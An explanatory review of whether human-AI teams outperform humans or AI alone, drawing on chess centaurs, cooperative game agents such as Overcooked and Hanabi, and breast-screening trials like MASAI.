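# Human-AI Teams in Real Decisions: Whether They Work Outside Games and Which Tasks to Give Them

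## What a human-AI team is and how to tell whether it works

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system that both contribute to the same decision or product. Examples are a radiologist who reads a scan with detection software and a programmer who writes part of a program and leaves the rest to a language model. Some researchers define the term more strictly. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a review of the terminology, quotes a definition by O'Neill and colleagues under which the human and the machine must depend on each other, hold distinct roles and work towards a common goal. On that view, they are a team only if the people recognise the machine as a member. The looser definition is enough for judging decisions, because a machine's advice can improve or spoil a diagnosis whether or not the doctor thinks of the machine as a colleague.

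Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments and found that human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of their two members. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have assumed the reverse. Much of the hope for such teams in medicine, courts and business comes from chess, where people playing with engines once beat both grandmasters and engines playing alone. The average covers many different tasks, so it doesn't show whether a team is a good idea for any one of them. The practical question is whether teams work where a mistake can harm a patient or a defendant, and if so, on which tasks.

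*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 empirical studies of human-AI teaming from 2015 to 2025. Games and entertainment made up 19% of them, more than any other specific field. Aviation and the military made up 12%, emergency response 11% and healthcare 9%. These last three figures probably overstate how much research took place in real working conditions, because studies were sorted by their task or its intended use, so a simulated exercise with volunteers can count as emergency response. Games are convenient to study because the rules settle who won, the result is immediate and nobody gets hurt, whereas in a hospital it may take months to learn the right answer.

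### Who does what

In most experiments the AI advises and the human decides, as in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) gives the example of an investor who gets a recommendation from software and weighs it against their own reading of the situation. The investor overrides the AI if their final decision goes against the recommendation. In a more equal version, the person and the AI each suggest a price for a stock, and the decision depends on how far the two agree.

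Another option is a deferral rule, which sends each case to either the human or the AI to decide. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, contrast this with advice, which produces two judgments that somebody has to combine. If a deferral rule picks the wrong one, the other has no chance to correct the decision. The rule must also account for the expert's time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the experts as a queue, in which the penalty for adding a case is higher when many are already waiting.

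The AI can also do the work while the human supervises. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this "human on the loop": the AI produces an answer, and a person reviews it and may change it, typically when the AI's confidence score is low. The same paper keeps "human in the loop" for cases that the person handles in place of the AI. (In ordinary talk "human in the loop" covers both, and a good deal else.)

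The people who build the system decide how closely the user supervises it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank AI agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat the level of autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a highly capable agent that must ask before every step has little autonomy.

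Users also change how much control they give an agent as they gain experience. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, new users of the company's programming agent, Claude Code, let it work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, that share is above 40%. Users also interrupt the agent more often, with the rate rising from about 5% to about 9% of work steps. Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. That may well be right, but neither figure measures how many of the agent's mistakes users catch.

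If no person takes part in individual cases, the arrangement is automation, even if people built the system and audit it once a year.

Finally, the human and the AI may work on one product, such as a report, a program or an advertisement. It then matters a lot who drafts and who comments. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Chen and Chan on creative work with language models. Non-experts who asked the model for feedback on their own drafts came closer to expert quality, while experts who let it write the draft did worse because its draft anchored them.

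### Better than the person, or better than both

Two different claims hide in the sentence "the team works". Augmentation means that the team does better than the human alone, whether or not it beats the AI alone. Complementarity means that it does better than the human alone and better than the AI alone; Vaccaro and colleagues and Campagner and colleagues call the same thing synergy. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition in terms of losses, where a loss is a measure of error over a set of cases:

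$$L_{team} < \min(L_{human}, L_{AI})$$

The word "augmentation" has a second meaning that can mislead. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) uses it for a collaborative style of use, in which the AI complements the user's work. By that definition, Anthropic (2026) classed 52% of conversations on Claude.ai in November 2025 as augmentation and 45% as automation. These percentages describe how people used the AI and don't measure whether anyone did better work.

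An example with invented numbers shows how far apart augmentation and complementarity can be. Suppose a human and an AI each answer 100 yes-or-no cases. The human alone gets 80 right, the AI alone gets 85 right, and both are wrong on 5, so at least one is right on 95. Both are right on 70, only the human is right on 10, and only the AI is right on 15. They therefore disagree on 25 cases. If the human keeps the shared answer whenever the two agree, the team's score depends only on how the human settles those 25. A human who picked the right side every time would score 95, the highest score the team could reach.

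Suppose the human picks the right answer in 13 of the 25 disagreements. The team then scores 70 + 13 = 83, which is better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone, so there is augmentation without complementarity. Tossing a coin for each disagreement would do almost as well, getting 12.5 right on average for a team score of 82.5. To beat the AI, the human has to choose correctly in at least 16 of the 25, because always siding with the AI already gets 15 right.

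Campagner and colleagues sort such cases by whether the human's first judgment, the AI's output and the final decision were each right or wrong, which makes eight possible patterns. Sorting the 100 cases in this way shows where the points went. Thirteen correct choices can come about in several ways, and this is one of them:

| Human's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
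|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 (correct overrides) | 4 (automation bias) |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | 7 (accepted corrections) | 8 (harmful overrides) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | | 100 | 83 | 17 |

Automation bias means accepting a machine's wrong advice when one would have decided correctly without it. It accounts for four of the team's wrong answers in the table, and eliminating it would raise the team's score to 87, just above the AI's. The person's stubbornness accounts for twice as many, because eight of the fourteen overrides replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Another person could also score 83 by keeping all ten of their own correct answers against the AI's wrong advice and accepting only three of its fifteen corrections. Training that person to be more sceptical of the AI would be the wrong remedy.

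Wrong advice can have a far larger effect than four cases in ten. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to about 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions and kept the first ten correct to build confidence, so the figures measure how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how often such errors happen in a clinic.

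The team's ceiling depends on how much its members' mistakes overlap. If the human still gets 80 cases right and the AI 85, but all 15 of the AI's mistakes are among the human's 20, the human is never right when the AI is wrong. The ceiling is then 85, and complementarity is impossible however well the two cooperate. Campagner and colleagues derive the general conditions for complementarity, which depend on whether either member can spot and correct the other's errors. When there are more than two possible answers, the ceiling can be a little higher, because discussion may lead the team to an answer that neither member had proposed.

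In experiments, human-AI teams sometimes outperform both the human and the AI working alone, and sometimes don't. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one research group that ran the same design on several tasks, with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, so the team did fourteen points better than people alone but four points worse than the AI. At classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%, a clear case of complementarity because the team beat both.

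### What a study has to measure

A study can distinguish these outcomes only if it has three arms: the human alone, the AI alone, and the team. Many studies leave out the AI alone. In the 100-case example, such a study would report a rise from 80 to 83. That rise is complementarity if the AI alone would have scored 81 but a loss if it would have scored 85, and the other two arms can't show which. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that when the AI is more accurate than the people using it, they can improve just by following it every time, and it is then hard to see why they should be involved, except for legal or ethical reasons.

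Leaving out people working alone also limits what a study can show. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) reports a large experiment that compared human-AI teams with human-human teams at making advertisements. Its authors acknowledge that, without people working alone, they cannot separate what the AI contributed from the burden of coordinating with any teammate.

Even when a study includes all three arms, its result depends on what "alone" means. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants managed stock in a simulated business, and the team averaged 0.534 against 0.484 for the better of the other two arms, a gain of about 10%. But a conventional planning algorithm gave recommendations to the participants in the human-only arm, and the language model in the AI-only arm used the same algorithm. That seems a sensible comparison for a firm that already uses such software, but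 it doesn't show how the team compares with an unaided person.

Every arm needs a ground truth, meaning a correct answer established later or independently, to score the decisions against. For a suspicious scan, a biopsy can supply it. Without a ground truth, a study can count how often people agreed with the AI but not how often they were right to agree. Ferrario and colleagues stress that complementarity can therefore only be measured afterwards. A doctor seeing a patient cannot look up whether this is one of the cases where the team does better, and if the correct answer were already available, nobody would need the AI. Ferrario and colleagues add that researchers must record the interaction, including what the human and the AI each proposed, as well as the final decision.

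Automation bias is especially easy to miss without such a record. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, tracked how participants changed their minds as they saw a heatmap from the AI and then its diagnosis with a confidence percentage. Accuracy generally fell after the heatmap and rose again after the diagnosis, so the final answers alone would not have shown the drop.

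A three-arm study may still be too short or too artificial to show how well the team can perform. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments and found tentative evidence that teams did better when participants learned how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with positive synergy when participants also got this feedback, and with negative synergy when they did not. The comparison is between different experiments, so other differences between them may explain the result, and the paper calls for experiments that vary feedback directly. Even so, the finding is a reason not to read too much into poor results from short laboratory studies that gave participants no feedback.

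### Aims other than accuracy

A team may beat both its members and still be a poor way to decide. Ferrario and colleagues note that complementarity is a relative standard, so two very unreliable members can meet it by being slightly less unreliable together. A gain over all cases can also hide a loss for one group of patients or defendants. And the gain may cost more than it is worth. If the human in the example improved enough to bring the team to 87, the organisation would be paying a person to consider all 100 cases to get two more right answers than the AI gives alone.

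A more accurate team can still be a worse choice if it is slower or more expensive. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring accuracy, speed, cost, mental effort, what the user learns and whether the user still feels in control. They want tests with real participants mainly for systems close to deployment, because such tests are slow and expensive.

Accountability and legitimacy can be reasons to keep a human role even where the AI alone is more accurate. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* that an AI system cannot bear responsibility for harm, so people should set the goals and sign off on consequential decisions. A court might therefore prefer the team that scores 83 to the machine that scores 85, accepting two more wrong decisions in every hundred. That choice is defensible, but the court can only weigh it if somebody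 has tested the machine alone.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* notes that the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act mandates human supervision of AI in high-impact areas, and that its General Data Protection Regulation protects people from significant decisions based solely on automated processing. According to the paper, the legislation does not define adequate supervision or specify the skills supervisors need.

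## Chess and cooperative games

Chess has the longest record of how human-AI teams perform as the machines improve. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later, he tried playing with a computer as his teammate.

Kasparov described the experiment in the *New York Review of Books* in 2010. He played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and each had a PC with a chess-playing program (an engine) of his choice and a database of a few million past games. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov attributed this to the engines catching both players' tactical mistakes, which removed his advantage in calculation. If so, the engines helped Topalov more. But six games are too few to prove much, and no engine played alone in León, so we can't tell from the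 match whether either player with his engine was better than the engine alone.

### The freestyle tournaments

Engines played alone in some of the "freestyle" tournaments that the website Playchess hosted from 2005 to 2008. Anyone could enter, with any mix of people and computers. In the first event, two entries of Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, went out before the quarter-finals, which ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) called the shocker of the event. One unattended machine got further, but a grandmaster working with a lesser machine then "completely outclassed" it, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*.

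A team called ZackS won the tournament. Onlookers assumed grandmasters were behind it, and one rumour named Kasparov. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the players as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs with American ratings of 1685 and 1398, who used three computers for analysis. Grandmasters are usually rated about 2500 or higher, so without a computer either man would have lost to almost any of his opponents.

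Kasparov drew from this the general lesson that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. He credited the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look very deeply into positions, which offset the grandmasters' better understanding of chess and other entrants' greater computing power.

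The first half of that claim has decent support, since several teams beat the lone engines in 2005. The second half, about procedure, rests largely on one team winning one tournament. Nobody tested the same people and hardware with different procedures, and a knockout between closely matched sides involves a good deal of luck. Kasparov may well be right that procedure mattered more than chess talent. The two amateurs' win at least shows that a team could succeed without much chess talent.

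Two years later, computers playing without human partners were doing better. One of them, a 32-processor machine called Mission Control, came first among more than a hundred entrants in the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It finished sixth in the ten-player final. Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* names the winners as Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, an international master and an expert on one of the main openings. Vasik Rajlich had also written Rybka, then one of the strongest engines, so the team's advantage may have come partly from knowing its software better than anyone else did.

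### What the humans did

The human contributed mostly by deciding where the engine should search more thoroughly, rather than by finding better moves by looking at the board. An engine cannot examine every possible continuation, so it concentrates on some and stops at a certain depth. A move that looks good at that depth can turn out badly a few moves later.

Wolff Morrow, a former American correspondence champion, described how he worked with an engine to Nastasio (2018), in *Talking modern correspondence chess*. He played out the engine's suggested plan for some moves, judged the resulting position, then went back and tried alternatives. He also used the engine to check his own ideas and moves that neither of them had considered. He listed candidate moves by type in a notepad, for example pawn moves and then knight moves, so that he wouldn't miss any. He did not always choose the move the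 engine scored highest. He did this work on a computer he had owned since 2008.

Players with several engines also had to settle disagreements between them. *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers*, a post on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, treats this as the main job of the human in a centaur, the chess world's word for a human with an engine. The human usually chose which program to follow when they disagreed, rather than adding chess judgment. This resembles a deferral rule, except that the choice is between machines. It also explains how a weak player could be useful, because someone can know that an engine misjudges certain endgames without being able to play them.

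The third part of the work was preparing openings, which could begin months before the game. Morrow read through an opponent's past games to find a favourite defence that nobody had properly tested. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, gives an example in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In a well-known line, castling on move 21 led to an endgame with an extra pawn, but it was a draw because the defender could set up a blockade. A published opening manual recommended castling, and the engines of the day also favoured it because of the extra pawn. Edwards won the game by playing a rook move instead. It led to a different endgame that was winning, but the win lay too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate.

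### Measuring freestyle play against engines alone

Tournament results depend on the luck of the pairings as well as the quality of the moves. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, checked the moves directly. He used the engine Stockfish 4, released in August 2013, to analyze games from all eight freestyle tournaments and from events in which computers played without people.

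Regan scored each performance in three ways. The simplest was the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice. The other two measured average error, which is how much worse the chosen move was than the best one in Stockfish's evaluation. One used the raw error, and the other scaled it down in lopsided positions, where players make larger errors. He excluded positions in which one side was already more than three pawns ahead.

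For 2005 to 2008, he compared 850 freestyle performances with a selection of 849 performances by computers alone. If the two groups had been equally good, about half of any list of top performances should have come from freestyle. On move-matching, freestyle took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On both measures of error, its share was slightly under half.

When two moves are equally good, choosing the one Stockfish lists second lowers a player's match rate but isn't a mistake. The error scores therefore seem closer to what a player cares about, and the teams had no lead on them. However, the comparison was somewhat unfair to the teams. The engines with the best error scores came from a series of test matches that allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, whereas freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the game plus some seconds per move.

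Using Stockfish to judge the moves also has limits. It rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players did, so it will sometimes have underrated a move that a longer search would have supported. Regan's answer is that an imprecise measure can still be used to compare two sets of games. He had also redone an earlier version of the study, which used Rybka 3 as the judge, because he feared bias, since many freestyle teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka.

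This and the tournament results make it likely that the best teams in those years had complementarity, but they don't establish it for the typical team. That would have required running the same engine on the same hardware with and without its human, and freestyle entrants chose their own engines and hardware.

### The advantage shrinks

Freestyle tournaments mostly stopped, but correspondence chess continued. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players use engines freely, and players have days for each move, so this is where people should have the best chance of improving on an engine.

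The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) keeps counts for the first 32 world championship finals. The figures for the 33rd come from the federation itself (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

| Final | Years | Games | Wins | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | 132 | 83 | 49 | 37% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 136 | 62 | 74 | 54% |
| 22nd | 2007–2010 | 136 | 56 | 80 | 59% |
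| 24th | 2009–2012 | 136 | 35 | 101 | 74% |
| 27th | 2011–2014 | 136 | 16 | 120 | 88% |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 136 | 13 | 123 | 90% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 9 | 127 | 93% |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 136 | 15 | 121 | 89% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 17 | 119 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 136 | 10 | 126 | 93% |

The champions' results show the same pattern. Marjan Šemrl of Slovenia won six of his sixteen games in ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*, and Aleksandr Dronov of Russia needed only three wins in ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*.

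The last two rows of the table make the games look more decisive than they were. In the 32nd final, one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, according to *32nd iccf wc statistics*, a post on chess.com. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that he seems to have forfeited nearly all his games, often in satisfactory positions. Edwards took the title with two wins, one against that player and the other through what must have been an opponent's clerical error in entering a move. Among the 120 games that did not involve the player with 13 losses, the chess.com post counts four decisive results, and The Spectator counts only one ordinary win.

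All ten wins in the 33rd final resulted from the sudden death of Dronov, by then a three-time champion. Tani reports that the ten players who beat him this way drew all their other games and share the title. The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players. By August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, all of them draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

### Does the human still add anything?

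Edwards argues that people made a difference at least until recently. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) denied that the best computers had simply prevailed in the 32nd final, saying that his new opening ideas and long manoeuvres were "computer checked but human inspired and directed". He thinks engines are weak at long-term planning when the pawns are locked and the position changes slowly.

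His best evidence is his game against Sergey Osipov in that final. Edwards had a four-step plan to lure one of Black's pawns down the board, and he manoeuvred for 37 moves to get it to advance a single square. He believed he could force the next advance too, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which allows a draw under the rules. He had to try something else, and the game was drawn on move 119. The plan may have looked further ahead than any engine could search, but it didn't change the result.

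The sceptics think there is little left for a person to do. In *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023), a discussion on a computer-chess forum, one participant attributed the run of draws to 17 versions of Stockfish playing each other. Another thought the only win might come from someone miscopying the engine's move, and a third added that a player might withdraw, which is close to what happened.

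Some of the strongest testimony on this side comes from Šemrl, a former world champion who won the 24th final. In ICCF's *Prediction Criterion System* (2024), he described recent practice as copying the game into a database, turning on the engine, walking the dog for a few hours and sending in the calculated move. The same document dates the loss of the "human factor" to more than a decade ago. It was arguing for a rule change, which was a reason to make current play look bad, but Šemrl chose to describe his own game this way.

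The timing of the change is also disputed. In 2018, Nastasio called the centaur the strongest chess player on the planet. Morrow said that year that self-play engines such as AlphaZero and Leela would not catch up with the knowledge stored in correspondence games unless their makers added those games. Five years later, Edwards wrote that neural-network engines had changed everything and that slow manoeuvring might be humans' main remaining hope. Morrow was right, though, that draws would become more common as players learned to choose safe defences and never lose.

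A high draw rate doesn't prove that the human contributes nothing. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with correct play, so once both sides stop making serious mistakes, a slightly better player can't turn that advantage into wins. The results would look much the same whether the humans all contributed a little or nothing. Entering an unattended engine, on a typical finalist's hardware, for a whole championship would help distinguish these cases, but these finals have no such entrant. Still, if any human advantage is now too small to win a game in two or three years of trying, it is a weak reason to keep a human in the loop. Chess has become the standard example for the prediction that automation overtakes teams as AI improves.

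Federation officials and players have responded by changing how they rank people who draw every game. Under the prediction system, on each move from the 11th to the 40th, a player must predict the opponent's reply and commit to an answer, and earns a point whenever the prediction is right. The system came into use as a tiebreak after an ICCF congress in Llandudno approved it. It rewards players for surprising their opponents with moves outside the computer's suggestions. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) put the draw rate in many tournaments at around 98% and announced a test of another scheme, which gives more credit for a draw with extra material. Both schemes may bring back the competition, but neither is evidence that people improve the moves, and the prediction system rewards them for guessing what another person (or that person's engine) will do.

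### When the AI is a partner

A chess engine gives advice that its user can ignore. In a cooperative game, the AI makes its own moves, and both players get the same score. In these games, an AI's playing strength is a poor guide to how good a teammate it is.

The reason lies in how developers often train game-playing agents. In self-play, an agent plays many games against or alongside copies of itself and gradually keeps what works. This is safe in a two-player contest such as chess because a strategy that holds up against a perfect opponent does at least as well against a weaker one. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, point out that this argument fails when the players are on the same side. An agent that relies on a perfect partner can do very badly with an imperfect one, because the partner's mistakes hurt them both.

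They tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a cramped kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. The pair scores for each soup. The agents trained by self-play were excellent with copies of themselves and much worse with people. An agent that relies on its partner to step aside at exactly the right moment will wait in a doorway if the partner doesn't move.

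Carroll and colleagues then recorded people playing together, trained a model to imitate them, and trained a new agent with that model as its partner. Although the model imitated people only crudely, the new agent generally did better with real people than the self-play agents did. It would have done worse than they did if each agent had been paired with copies of itself.

Poor play by humans is only part of the trouble. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain the other part with a game about levers. Two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers, and they get paid only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents that train together will settle on one of the nine and collect 1 every time. But which of the nine is an accident of training. If two such agents from separate training runs meet,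 they match only one time in nine:

$$\tfrac{1}{9} \times 1 \approx 0.11$$

If both had picked the odd lever out, they would have received 0.9. Two strangers who thought about it would probably choose that lever, because it is the only one that both can single out. The self-play agents play perfectly by a private convention that a newcomer doesn't know.

Private conventions matter a lot in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order, and they can share information about the cards only through a limited number of hints. Agents that train together can give a hint a second meaning, so that "this card is red" also tells the partner to throw away a different card, which a human partner would not know. The Other-Play method discourages such codes by shuffling interchangeable labels, such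 as the colours, during training, so that a code tied to a particular colour stops working. In a preliminary test with people, agents trained this way scored higher than ordinary self-play agents.

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play with a learned agent, Other-Play, and with an older kind of program that followed rules written by a person. The scores showed no statistically significant difference, but players clearly preferred the rule-based partner on nearly every question about teamwork and generally viewed the learned agent negatively. A study that recorded only scores would have missed this preference, which matters outside the laboratory because people can stop using a partner they dislike.

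In Overcooked, the agent that scores higher with people is sometimes also the one they prefer. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent without human data by pairing it with varied partners, including early versions that were still bad at the game. The agent learned to cope with different habits and levels of skill. It scored higher with people than the agents it was compared with, and people strongly preferred it.

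The studies above are several years old, and their agents were small networks trained for one game. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, still trained an agent with only itself as a partner, but varied the kitchen, using software that can generate billions of solvable layouts. A routine that depends on where one pot stands won't work in the next kitchen, so the agent has to learn more general habits, such as keeping out of the way. It outperformed competing methods when working with real people. This suggests that earlier agents failed as much because they practised in too few environments as because they practised only with themselves.

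Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained stand-ins for human Hanabi players on a large collection of human games so that researchers can test new agents cheaply. They released only 3,079 of those games, to encourage methods that need little human data. The stand-ins can show whether an agent fits in with human conventions, but not how frustrating people find it to play with, and that frustration was the main finding of the experiment with real people four years earlier.

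### What games have that other work lacks

Kasparov (2017) himself warned against carrying chess over too directly. Chess has strict rules and a clear goal, he wrote, while business, education and investing have no such tidy framework. Five differences matter most for human-AI teams:

- **Fixed rules.** What a player learned about an engine's weaknesses last year applies to the same engine this year. In most jobs the cases, the procedures and the law keep changing.
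- **A known score.** Everybody agrees who won, or how many soups the cooks served. For many real decisions the ground truth is disputed or never comes to light.
- **Fast feedback.** A freestyle game took an afternoon. Correspondence finals take years, but a player can check an idea on an engine the same evening.
- **Unlimited practice.** Agents can play millions of games, and two amateurs with three computers can rehearse for as long as they like. There is no comparable supply of rare diseases.
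- **No one harmed by a loss.** Anybody could enter a freestyle tournament with an untried procedure, which is how ZackS came to win one. A hospital can't let a hundred teams try out their own methods on patients to see which is best.

These conditions help people learn to work with a machine, so teams elsewhere might do worse than the centaurs of 2005. But the same conditions helped engines become so strong that people had little left to add. Where rules shift and the right answer is known only later, machines may also improve more slowly, and people could stay useful for longer than they did in chess.

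In chess, both sides also have all the data all the time. Kasparov contrasts this with poker, in which players must act without seeing each other's cards. A chess player and an engine therefore have the same information about the position, and the human can only help by processing it differently. A doctor, however, may have noticed that a patient is frightened or has stopped taking the tablets listed in the record. Even a stronger program won't have that information unless someone has entered it.

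## Reading mammograms and chest X-rays

Breast screening offers some of the best evidence on whether doctors and AI work well together, because researchers have run large trials in ordinary clinics and biopsies can confirm whether a suspicious finding is cancer.

In European screening programmes, two radiologists usually read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Most mammograms are normal, and many countries are short of breast radiologists, so hospitals have a strong reason to use software for some of this reading.

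### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial MASAI, short for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence, compared double reading with a procedure in which an AI system determined how many radiologists read each image. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to one or the other. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the AI-supported procedure:

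1. Software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above the software also marked suspicious areas, but they had instructions to read the image first and switch on the marks at the end.
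4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for further tests, and could take a difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues. For roughly the top 1% of scores, they had instructions to recall her unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm.

A person therefore read every mammogram and made every final decision. The early results below come from Hernström and colleagues. The sensitivity and specificity figures come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (2026), and the interval cancer count comes from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

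| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (recalled, no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms.

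The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years. They tend to be aggressive, and some are cancers the radiologists missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The data are therefore compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more.

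The researchers tested whether AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse on this measure. The upper end of the interval, 18%, is just inside that margin, so they could call AI-supported reading non-inferior, but they did not prove that it reduces interval cancers. Many reports missed this distinction. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) credited the AI with "a 12% reduction", and ThePrint reported that the earlier gains had translated into fewer cancer diagnoses in the years after screening. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly described the reduction as nonsignificant. The best single guess is still that AI-supported reading modestly reduces interval cancers.

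The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger. Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening caught. In the AI group, screening caught 338 of 420 (80.5%), and the other 82 were interval cancers. Most of the improvement came from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

Finding more cancers helps only if they would have done harm. After two years, the AI group had 420 known cancers and the other group had 355. Random assignment should have made the groups similar, so the other group probably had many similar cancers that nobody had yet diagnosed. Some of those would turn up at the next screening, and some might never cause harm. Hernström and colleagues think most of the extra cancers were worth finding, since 53 of the 76 extra cancers found at screening were invasive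 and the lowest grade of in situ cancer (which has not spread into surrounding tissue) did not increase. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, with 100 in the AI group and 67 in the other.

### What the radiologists added, and the missing arm

MASAI's radiologists used their own judgment alongside the software. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women with the highest scores. Recalling the rest would have added about 400 recalls, and probably several hundred false alarms to the 772 that occurred. The radiologists also recalled 169 women because of symptoms the women had reported, which software that analyzes only the image cannot take into account.

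The MASAI trial shows augmentation, because AI-supported reading found more cancers than two radiologists did without AI. It does not show whether there was complementarity, because it did not test the AI alone. The AI would need its own threshold for recalling women if it worked alone, and it might have done better or worse than the team.

MASAI also can't show which part of the procedure helped, because it used AI both to choose the number of readers and to mark the image. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review, treats these as separate uses. Practice may have mattered too, since the gain in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% over the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to the software and learned to trust it as test results came back for the women they had recalled, though the change could also be chance.

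An earlier Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to including the missing arm. Two radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of the same 55,581 women, so the researchers could compare several combinations. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus the AI detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and the AI alone detected 2% fewer. The mixed pair therefore found about 6% more than the AI alone. This is encouraging but doesn't establish complementarity, because a reader can always find more cancers by recalling more women. The "AI alone" result also involved radiologists, who met to discuss the images the AI had flagged before anyone recalled the woman.

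*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, a study of past Danish mammograms, suggests that such a pair might do well because the AI and the radiologist make different mistakes. The AI system was about as accurate as the first of the two radiologists, but it missed more of the cancers that radiologists had caught at screening and caught more of those that surfaced later. Part of the first difference arises because a cancer counted as caught at screening only if the radiologists had caught it.

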